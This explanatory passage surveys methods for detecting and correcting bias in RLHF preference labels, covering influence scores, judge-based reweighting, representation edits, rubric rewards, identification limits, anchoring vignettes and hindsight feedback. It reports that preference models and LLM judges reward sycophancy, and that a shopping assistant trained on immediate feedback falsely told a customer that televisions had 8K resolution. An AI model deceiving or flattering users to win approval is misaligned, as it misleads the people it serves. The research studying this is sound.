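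Suppose a model has a single setting, its bonus for length. Per unit of bonus, the penalty on the trusted set rises by 0.3, and the penalty on one label falls by 0.5 because its rater chose the longer response. If $H$ is 0.25, the label's influence is −0.3 × (1/0.25) × (−0.5) = +0.6. The influence is positive, so the label is harmful by the trusted set's standard.

The developer specifies which bias to remove by choosing the trusted set. To find length bias, Min and colleagues used pairs in which the better response was also short, and 50 pairs were enough. The trusted set has to resemble the training data. In one test, the method performed only slightly better than chance when the set came from a different dataset.

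The method was tested on 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, with some labels deliberately flipped. In one version, 6.6% of the labels were flipped so that the longer response won, and in another, 4.2% were flipped so that the more sycophantic one won. A flipped label had a higher influence score than an unflipped one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy, where guessing would give 50%.

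At 71%, a developer who tries to remove sycophantic labels will also remove many good ones. If the scores of flipped and unflipped labels follow bell curves of equal width, catching half of the roughly 625 flipped labels would also flag about 3,100 unflipped ones.

Min and colleagues also tried the method on the original human labels, which few of these studies do. People reviewed the 100 labels that looked most harmful by the length standard and judged 47 of them wrong, compared with 13 of 100 labels picked at random. This shows that the method finds bad labels in real data, though not that length caused the errors. Since 38 of the 100 flagged labels were correct and 15 were ties, a developer should send flagged labels to another rater instead of reversing them automatically.

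### Giving suspect labels less weight

A developer can also keep every label and reduce the influence of doubtful ones. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have an AI judge estimate the probability $D$ that a cognitive bias affected the rater's choice. They convert it into a weight,

$$\beta = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big),$$

and put the weight inside the usual training penalty:

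$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\,]\big).$$

The weight is one half when $D$ equals the threshold $\theta$, and $k$ controls how steeply the weight falls around $\theta$. In the main experiment, $k$ is 30 and $\theta$ is 0.4. A choice with a 50% probability of bias gets a weight of $\sigma(30 \times (0.4 - 0.5)) = \sigma(-3) = 0.047$. At 30%, the weight is 0.953, so a modest change in the judge's estimate can determine whether a label counts almost fully or hardly at all.

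Suppose three raters choose a biased answer over a correct one, and a fourth chooses the correct one. Ordinary training gives the correct answer a 25% chance of winning, which puts its score 1.1 points behind. If the judge gives the three biased choices a $D$ of 0.5 and the correct choice a $D$ of 0.3, minimizing the total penalty puts the correct answer 2.6 points ahead. But if the judge swaps these values, the correct answer ends up 4.9 points behind, much worse than with no correction.

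The judge's own biases therefore matter a great deal. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three language models as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), which chose sycophantic responses roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A judge with this bias could give full weight to labels that reward flattery and discount the rest. Newer models may be less biased, but a developer would have to test them.

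Horter and colleagues trained a language model on questions designed to trigger 29 cognitive biases, such as anchoring (giving too much weight to the first piece of information). They constructed the preference labels themselves instead of collecting them from human raters, and marked the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the least biased one. They then measured how often the model gave the least biased answer.

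| Training | Least biased answer given |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| Ordinary preference training | 1.8% |
| Training with the judge's weights | 67.6% |

The gain depended on how often the judge detected the bias. It exceeded 80 points for the 21 biases that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, and was at most 1 point for the four that it detected less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues observe that poor judging did no further damage, but this is weak reassurance because ordinary training had already left almost no correct answers for it to reduce.

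At least in this experiment, the method required knowing which biases to correct. The researchers used 20 checked examples of each bias to find where the judge was systematically wrong, then reversed its verdicts in those cases.

The weights depend on which response the rater chose, so a label from a rater who resists a tempting mistake keeps a high weight. When Horter and colleagues based the weights only on whether the question was likely to trigger a bias, the benefit disappeared. However, each of their questions paired a biased answer with a better one, so discounting a biased choice lost no useful information. A flattering chatbot response may also be the clearer of the two, in which case discounting the label discards evidence about clarity. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting an AI system override people's stated preferences risks paternalism.

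Wang and colleagues reweight labels without a judge. They estimate each training pair's *susceptibility*, meaning how the model's benchmark results would change if that pair counted more. Their benchmark, RM-Bench, presents right and wrong answers in plain and elaborate styles. They calculate weights meant to raise accuracy when the wrong answer is more elaborate and lower it when the right answer is. Retraining on the reweighted Skywork labels raised accuracy by 14.2 points in the first case and lowered it by 14.0 in the second. They intended the drop, since the model had been getting some of those pairs right because of their style. When both answers had the same style, accuracy fell by only 1.5 points.

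This correction also removed wanted content. On requests that a system should answer rather than refuse, accuracy fell by 44.1 points when the right answer was the more elaborate one. Wang and colleagues traced much of this fall to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal. The correction had given these pairs less weight, partly because the preferred response was longer. Restoring their normal weight reduced the fall to 13.3 points without weakening the correction for style.

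### Editing the model's internal representation

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, correct a finished preference model without retraining it. The model turns each response into a long list of numbers, $h$, and calculates the score from that list. To locate a bias, they average the lists for examples with the feature, subtract the average for examples without it, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$, and the edit removes whatever part of $h$ lies along it:

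$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

Suppose $p$ and $h$ have only two entries each, with $p = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 1)$. Then $p \cdot h$ is 2, and $h_{\text{new}} = h - 2p$ is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along $p$. The developer has to name the bias to collect the examples, but needs no new approval labels.

The edit worked well for length. In an older model that favored long responses, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Several newer models had the opposite bias. Their developers had used data meant to remove the preference for length, and the models sometimes scored a short wrong answer to a math problem above a long correct one. The edit reduced this bias too. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a later version of the general test, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

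Subtracting a bias direction from a preference model's internal representations did not work for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions that each model scored correctly when the user offered no opinion, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five models then favored the wrong answer on 24% to 63% of these questions. Subtracting the direction couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. The direction for agreement overlaps with useful information about quality, so subtracting it removes some of both.

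The same difficulty can arise with simpler features. Fein and colleagues also removed the models' bias toward confident statements. At full strength, the edit raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. At half strength, the second model's correlation stayed at 0.35. A developer therefore has to tune the edit for each model. These tests mostly used questions with known answers, so they provide little evidence about open-ended advice.

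### Fixing the direction of each reward

Another approach prevents a preference model from rewarding the wrong behavior in the first place. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, replace the usual score with a weighted sum,

$$r = \sum_i w_i x_i,$$

where each $x_i$ is an AI grader's score for one behavior, such as overstating certainty. They drew up a rubric of 329 behaviors from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude and used 89 of them in their experiments. The training process estimates the weights from rankings of responses. A developer can require the weight on a desirable behavior to be zero or more, and the weight on an undesirable one to be zero or less.

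The rankings came from language models following the constitution, not from human raters. Rankings from one of them, Gemma 3 12B, produced a positive weight on sycophancy even though the constitution discourages it. That reward would not have been visible in an ordinary preference model. If the weights are 1 for accuracy and 0.3 for sycophancy, a fully sycophantic response with an accuracy of 0.6 scores 0.9, higher than an honest one with an accuracy of 0.8. With the weight on sycophancy set to zero, the honest response scores higher by 0.2. The bias could still return through another behavior. If flattering responses are also warmer, training could raise the weight on warmth, which the sign rule allows.

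The rubric handles warranted agreement better than the internal edit does. To score sycophancy, the grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a fresh response, and checks whether the substance of the judgement changes. Praise for a good poem doesn't count as sycophancy if the system would have praised the poem anyway. When Gaebler and colleagues increased the penalty on this score, the trained systems' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. This held for written arguments, which weren't in the training data. The improvement came from a penalty the researchers set by hand, so it doesn't show how much the sign rule achieves by itself.

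A second experiment suggests that the rubric's list of behaviors can matter more than the sign rules. Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels to favor job recommendations that fit gender stereotypes. Ordinary preference models passed the bias on to the systems trained with them, while rubric-based models mostly didn't, with or without sign rules. The rubric can record that a system treats men and women differently, but not which group benefits, so the model could hardly learn to reward the stereotype. This protection might work against a bias that nobody had noticed in the labels.

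The same restriction can exclude things people value. A quality missing from the rubric can affect the score only through items that correlate with it, and Gaebler and colleagues warn that training could push a system towards unwanted behaviors that the rubric omits. They trained their systems to imitate the highest-scoring responses, which optimizes the score less strongly than reinforcement learning would.

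### Letting a model name the bias

*RewardExplainer* (2026) automates the search for biases. A model examines a preference model's choices and proposes features that may explain them, which could uncover biases that no developer had thought to test for. The method then adds each suspected feature to rejected responses and trains the preference model on the resulting pairs, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues do with features they chose themselves.

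Someone still has to decide whether a feature that predicts approval deserves that approval. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, the preference models strongly favored lists, but people chose the list versions about as often as the models did, and training against lists moved the models further from human judgement. An automatic search could easily propose list formatting as a bias anyway.

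## Can a model tell preference from a tendency to approve?

Even unlimited labels can't show whether a feature deserves the approval it gets, because different explanations for that approval can predict exactly the same labels. This is an *identification* problem. Scales that measure the wish to look good have the same problem, because a high score fits both a virtuous person and a boastful one. Trying to separate preference from a tendency to approve also assumes that raters have a preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that they always do.

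### Leniency that every rater shares

Suppose two raters score the same two responses. Leaving out noise, two different explanations fit their scores equally well:

| | Raters neutral on average | Raters lenient on average |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of responses A and B | 6 and 5 | 5 and 4 |
| Offsets of raters 1 and 2 | +1 and −1 | +2 and 0 |
| Rater 1's scores for A and B | 7 and 6 | 7 and 6 |
| Rater 2's scores for A and B | 5 and 4 | 5 and 4 |

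The scores show that A is a point better than B and that rater 1 is two points more lenient than rater 2. They can't show whether the two raters are lenient overall.

The many-facet Rasch model also can't separate the severity raters share from the overall quality of the responses, because adding one constant to every response's quality and every rater's severity changes no predicted rating. Overlap between raters puts them all on one scale, but that scale has no natural zero. Analysts often set the average severity to zero by convention, which doesn't show that the raters are neutral.

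Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which responses ordinary RLHF favors, but it matters when a developer relies on the absolute score. Suppose a company will release a system once its average score reaches 7. If the system averages 7.4 but every rater scores it 0.8 points too high, the corrected average is 6.6, which is too low for release.

Preference models trained on choices have no natural zero either. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model that gives each response an average value and a spread, to allow for disagreement. Adding a constant to all the averages, or multiplying all the averages and spreads by the same positive number, doesn't change any predicted choice. The paper proves that also measuring the chance that each response's value exceeds each of two fixed thresholds removes this ambiguity.

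For example, suppose 4 means "acceptable" and 7 means "excellent". If 84% of raters call a response at least acceptable and 16% call it excellent, the thresholds lie one standard deviation below and above the average, so the average is 5.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5. But if every rater is half a point too generous, a response that deserves 5.0 would get the same ratings. The thresholds are defined on the raters' own scale, which shifts with any leniency they all share.

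### A taste that every rater shares

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) prove a similar result for bias linked to a response's content. In their model, each rater $k$ adds a personal bonus $\theta_k$ to any response with a particular attribute, such as length. Their method estimates these bonuses while training the AI system with direct preference optimization.

The same model can describe a taste for agreement. Suppose three raters choose between a response that corrects a user's false claim and one that agrees with it:

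| | Agreement is overrated | Agreement is good |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the correction | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Quality of the agreeing response | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Raters' bonuses for agreement | +0.3, +0.8, +1.3 | −0.5, 0, +0.5 |
| Chance that each rater picks the correction | 55%, 43%, 31% | 55%, 43%, 31% |

If enough raters judge the same pairs, an analyst can tell from their choices how much their bonuses for agreement differ. The choices don't determine the average bonus, because the analyst can subtract any amount from every rater's bonus and add it to the quality of the agreeing response without changing the predicted choices. But the developer needs the average. A trained system can't reproduce the differences between raters because it doesn't know which rater it is writing for, but it can easily learn a taste that they share.

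The choice of explanation has a large effect on training. Attributing an amount $c$ to quality instead of bias multiplies the odds of a response with the attribute by $e^{c/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting system. With $c = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the odds are multiplied by about 55.

Ferrara and colleagues suggest that a developer either keep the attribute as common as it was in the starting system or set a target, such as using men's and women's names equally often. They call this choice "a normative decision" that the labels don't determine.

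One test of the method used 60 simulated raters with known biases and responses signed with names that suggested a gender and a race. Ordinary training raised the probability of a favored type of name from 0.5 to 0.96, and the correction removed 81% to 95% of that shift. On MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 choices by 227 real raters, the correction removed about half of the increase in response length that ordinary training caused.

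Treating the whole shared taste as bias makes sense for names, since a signature doesn't improve an answer. It is harder to justify for length, because the extra content makes some long answers better. Ferrara and colleagues found no loss in judged quality, which is reassuring, but the judges might have tastes of their own.

Developers can learn even less from the data without records of who gave each label. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that they can't learn which response has the higher average value across different types of users. Suppose 70% of users favor response A by 1 unit in the Bradley–Terry model, while 30% favor B by 3 units. A wins 52.6% of choices, even though B has the higher average value. If all users favored A by 0.1 units, A would win 52.5%.

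### A shift that survives averaging

A bias can distort the labels even if it affects only some of them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider raters whose judgement changes under stressful work. Let $p_0$ be the usual chance that raters prefer a certain response, $f$ the share of labels given under stress, and $\delta$ the change that stress causes. The overall chance becomes

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta.$$

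If stress affects 20% of labels and adds 15 percentage points to the chance of choosing a response in those labels, a response that would have been chosen 50% of the time is chosen 53% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted exactly to this figure gives the response an extra lead of 0.12. Training can enlarge the effect by the same exponential rule as before, and with $\lambda = 0.1$, the odds of that response more than triple.

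More labels wouldn't remove this shift, and shared working conditions make it harder to detect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between raters in a group. Their labels are only as informative as those of about 48 independent raters. The standard error of a 50% preference rate is then about 7 points instead of 1.6, so a 3-point shift would be indistinguishable from random variation.

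These numbers are only illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters who spend longer with distressing material will increasingly prefer responses that validate the user unconditionally. A company with records for each rater could test this if it accounted for changes in the mix of tasks and also had labels from less stressed raters. If every rater were equally stressed from the first label to the last, the company would have nothing to compare, and the shift would look like a real preference.

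### Any behavior fits any preferences

Each model so far relies on the assumption that raters tend to choose what they value, apart from a bias of a known form. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what can be inferred without that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behavior and includes all the person's mistakes. An observer sees only the behavior, $\pi = p(R)$.

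They prove that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that behavior. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behavior.

Suppose a rater always picks the more flattering response. Three accounts fit perfectly:

| What the rater wants | How the rater chooses |
|---|---|
| Flattery | Picks the response they value most |
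| Honesty | Picks the response they value least |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit of picking flattery |

More observations can't help, because the theorem applies even to an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation. Scientists usually handle this sort of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that choosing the simplest one leads to wrong answers here. Each account in the table needs little more than a description of the behavior itself. A realistic account needs a longer program because it also has to specify each bias in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

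They don't prove this last step, and it is the weakest part of the argument. Human behavior is complicated, so any program that reproduces it will be long. If people pursue goals and make characteristic mistakes, a program that works the same way might be among the shortest.

The reply doesn't address the reversed account, in which a person wants the opposite and always fails to get it. That account needs only two extra minus signs, so it is only slightly less simple, and no later observation will give further reason to reject it. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that in physics, two theories with identical predictions are equally useful. But an AI system that acts on someone's wants would do opposite things under the two accounts.

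Another reply is that people work out what others want all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people do this with shared assumptions that they didn't learn from behavior alone. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand that only one unlikely hand can beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet, and there are two possible explanations. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the unlikely hand.

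They call the missing ingredients *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake. The theorem doesn't show that these assumptions must be elaborate.

### What modest assumptions buy

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested several assumptions on simulated people moving around a grid with good and bad squares. Some were overconfident, for instance, and others were short-sighted. The researchers used each person's movements to infer what they wanted, then calculated how much reward a good planner would collect by acting on that inference.

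| Assumption about the simulated person | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| We know what they want in some tasks | 89.5% |
| They are close to rational, with biases to learn | 86.4% |
| They are rational apart from random errors | 79.7% |
| They are perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| They plan the same way in similar tasks, and nothing more | 2.6% |

Assuming that people roughly pursue their goals was enough to keep the inference from failing almost completely. But the inference could also fail badly when it assumed perfect rationality. It recovered only 8.5% of the reward under that assumption when the simulated person made random errors but no systematic ones.

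The experiment involved no real people, and the neural network that learned the biases was imprecise. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, an exact planning model recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with about 87% for the learned models. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, AI systems will need some knowledge of human biases as well as flexible learning.

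A known bias can even make it easier to infer what a person wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational walker moves away from a hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell from the route which one is larger. An optimistic walker takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. The observer can then identify that reward from the route, but only if they know that the walker is optimistic.

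The Bradley–Terry model assumes that raters usually choose the response they value more, which rules out a rater who always picks the worse one. That assumption doesn't determine the raters' shared leniency or taste, so a developer who wants to estimate them needs information that ordinary labels don't contain.

### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers face a similar problem when people use the same words differently. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) ask people to rate themselves and characters in short stories called anchoring vignettes. Everyone reads the same stories, so if two people rate a character differently, they are probably using the scale differently.

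The researchers studied, among other topics, how much say people have in government. In a vignette from *mexchn*, a dataset from pilot surveys in China and Mexico, Alison has no clean drinking water. She and her neighbors support an opposition candidate who has promised to fix this and seems likely to win. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* describes the main result: people in a nondemocratic state rated their own political influence higher than people in a democracy did, but the difference proved spurious when the researchers accounted for how each group used the scale.

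In thumbs-up data, a per-user baseline can't be used to distinguish a generous user from one who gets good responses. A developer could use the method to solve this problem by asking users to score their own chatbot conversation and two sample conversations that everyone sees.

| User | Own conversation | Weaker sample | Better sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Petra | 6 | 3 | 5 |

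Omar scored his own conversation higher than Petra scored hers, but he placed his between the two samples, while she placed hers above both. Petra was probably more satisfied than Omar and rates more harshly.

Vignettes estimate differences in raters' offsets and, with two or more samples, in how far raters stretch the scale. They don't reveal leniency that all raters share, because the samples' true quality is unknown.

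The lecture notes *Anchoring Vignettes* list two assumptions: people use the scale the same way for the vignettes as for themselves, and each vignette represents the same true level for everyone. The first assumption fails if users are kinder to conversations they took part in. Flattery is a particular problem because a compliment to Petra pleases her more than a compliment to a stranger in a sample conversation, so the method would count her pleasure at being flattered as real satisfaction. The second assumption fails if a sample conversation is political and users on opposite sides understand it differently.

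Vignettes can also help check groups of raters. *Anchoring vignettes as a diagnostic tool for cross-national incomparability of survey measures* uses them in nine European countries to find places where people use a scale unusually. A developer could use them to find labelling companies whose raters do the same.

### Test items with known answers

An answer key can reveal leniency that all raters share. Suppose raters give a thumbs-up to 90% of the correct answers in a test set and 30% of the wrong ones. On new questions, they approve of 72% of the answers. If $\pi$ is the share of new answers that are correct, then

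$$0.72 = 0.9\,\pi + 0.3\,(1-\pi), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = 0.7.$$

Stricter raters who approved 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones would have approved 59% of the same system's answers.

Developers can also use questions with known answers to measure a preference for agreement that raters share. They show the same wrong answer to two random groups of raters. One group sees a prompt in which the user suggests that answer, and the other sees a prompt in which the user expresses no view. If 45% of the first group and 30% of the second approve, agreement has added 15 percentage points, or 0.65 on the log-odds scale. The answer is equally wrong in both cases, so its correctness can't explain the difference. This difference estimates the average bonus for agreement, which Ferrara and colleagues' method can't determine from the raters' choices alone.

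Relying on test items assumes that raters have the same leniency and tastes on those items as on everything else. Shah and colleagues make a similar assumption about their simulated people and call it a strong one, since people may have different biases in different tasks. Raters might take more care if they recognize a test. They may also reward agreement more when the question is about a quarrel with a friend, which has no answer key, than when it is about a capital city. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the pull towards agreement varied a good deal between factual and moral claims.

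The extra items need to address what the ordinary labels leave undetermined. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' driving game, a formula based on points could fail to identify the true values. When they added artificial comparisons to address this, the learned values produced near-optimal driving more often, whichever set of human labels they started with.

### Randomly assigned wording

Reversing a question for a random half of the raters estimates acquiescence, even if every rater has the same amount.

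| Response | "Acceptable?" Yes | "Should be rejected?" Yes | Acquiescence | Corrected approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 80% | 30% | 5 points | 75% |
| Plain | 70% | 40% | 5 points | 65% |

The flattering response leads by 10 points both before and after the correction. A rater who likes flattery says yes to the original question and no to the reversed one, so reversing the wording doesn't reveal that preference. The correction also assumes that acquiescence affects both wordings equally and that the questions are true opposites, and random assignment can't guarantee either assumption.

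A developer can also randomly assign raters different instructions. Suppose 60% of raters pick the flattering response when asked which they prefer, and 45% do when asked which is more accurate. The wording caused the 15-point difference. Whether that difference is bias depends on which question the developer wanted raters to answer.

### Judgements made after the outcome

When raters judge advice, they have to predict whether it will work, and the system that gave the advice can influence that prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to predict by showing raters a simulated outcome before they give feedback. A language model simulates the outcome without seeing what the AI system told the user, so the system can't improve the outcome by raising false hopes. The simulation may still contain errors.

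In their main test, a shopping assistant had access to the features of three products, but the customer didn't. The researchers trained one version of the assistant on feedback given straight after the conversation and another on feedback given after the outcome. A language model played the customer and supplied both kinds of feedback. In one case, the customer insisted on a television with 8K resolution when none of the three had it. The version trained on immediate feedback falsely said that two of the televisions were 8K, while the other said that none were.

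Two hundred people then used the two assistants and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, first after deciding whether to buy and again after learning whether the product met their needs.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
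| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True benefit was −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best purchase scored 1. Before the outcome, the two assistants looked equally good. The difference between satisfaction before and after the outcome estimates one part of the content-linked bias, the approval a response gets by creating false expectations. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, that part was about 1.1 points.

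The comparison doesn't correct the other terms. A lenient rater is probably lenient both times, so the leniency cancels when one score is subtracted from the other but remains in each score. A customer who enjoyed being flattered may still enjoy it after seeing that the product works. Results from separate tests fit this. After training only on shopping, the hindsight version's average score on questions about made-up content rose from 0.44 to 0.50, while its sycophancy rate barely fell, from 0.685 to 0.667.

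Hindsight feedback relies on the outcome to show how good the advice was. But a sensible recommendation can turn out badly by chance, and a rater who sees only that outcome may blame the assistant. Averaging over many outcomes solves this if the simulation produces good and bad luck about as often as real life does. It is easy to simulate whether a television has 8K resolution, but Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for decisions whose consequences unfold over many stages, such as a career change.
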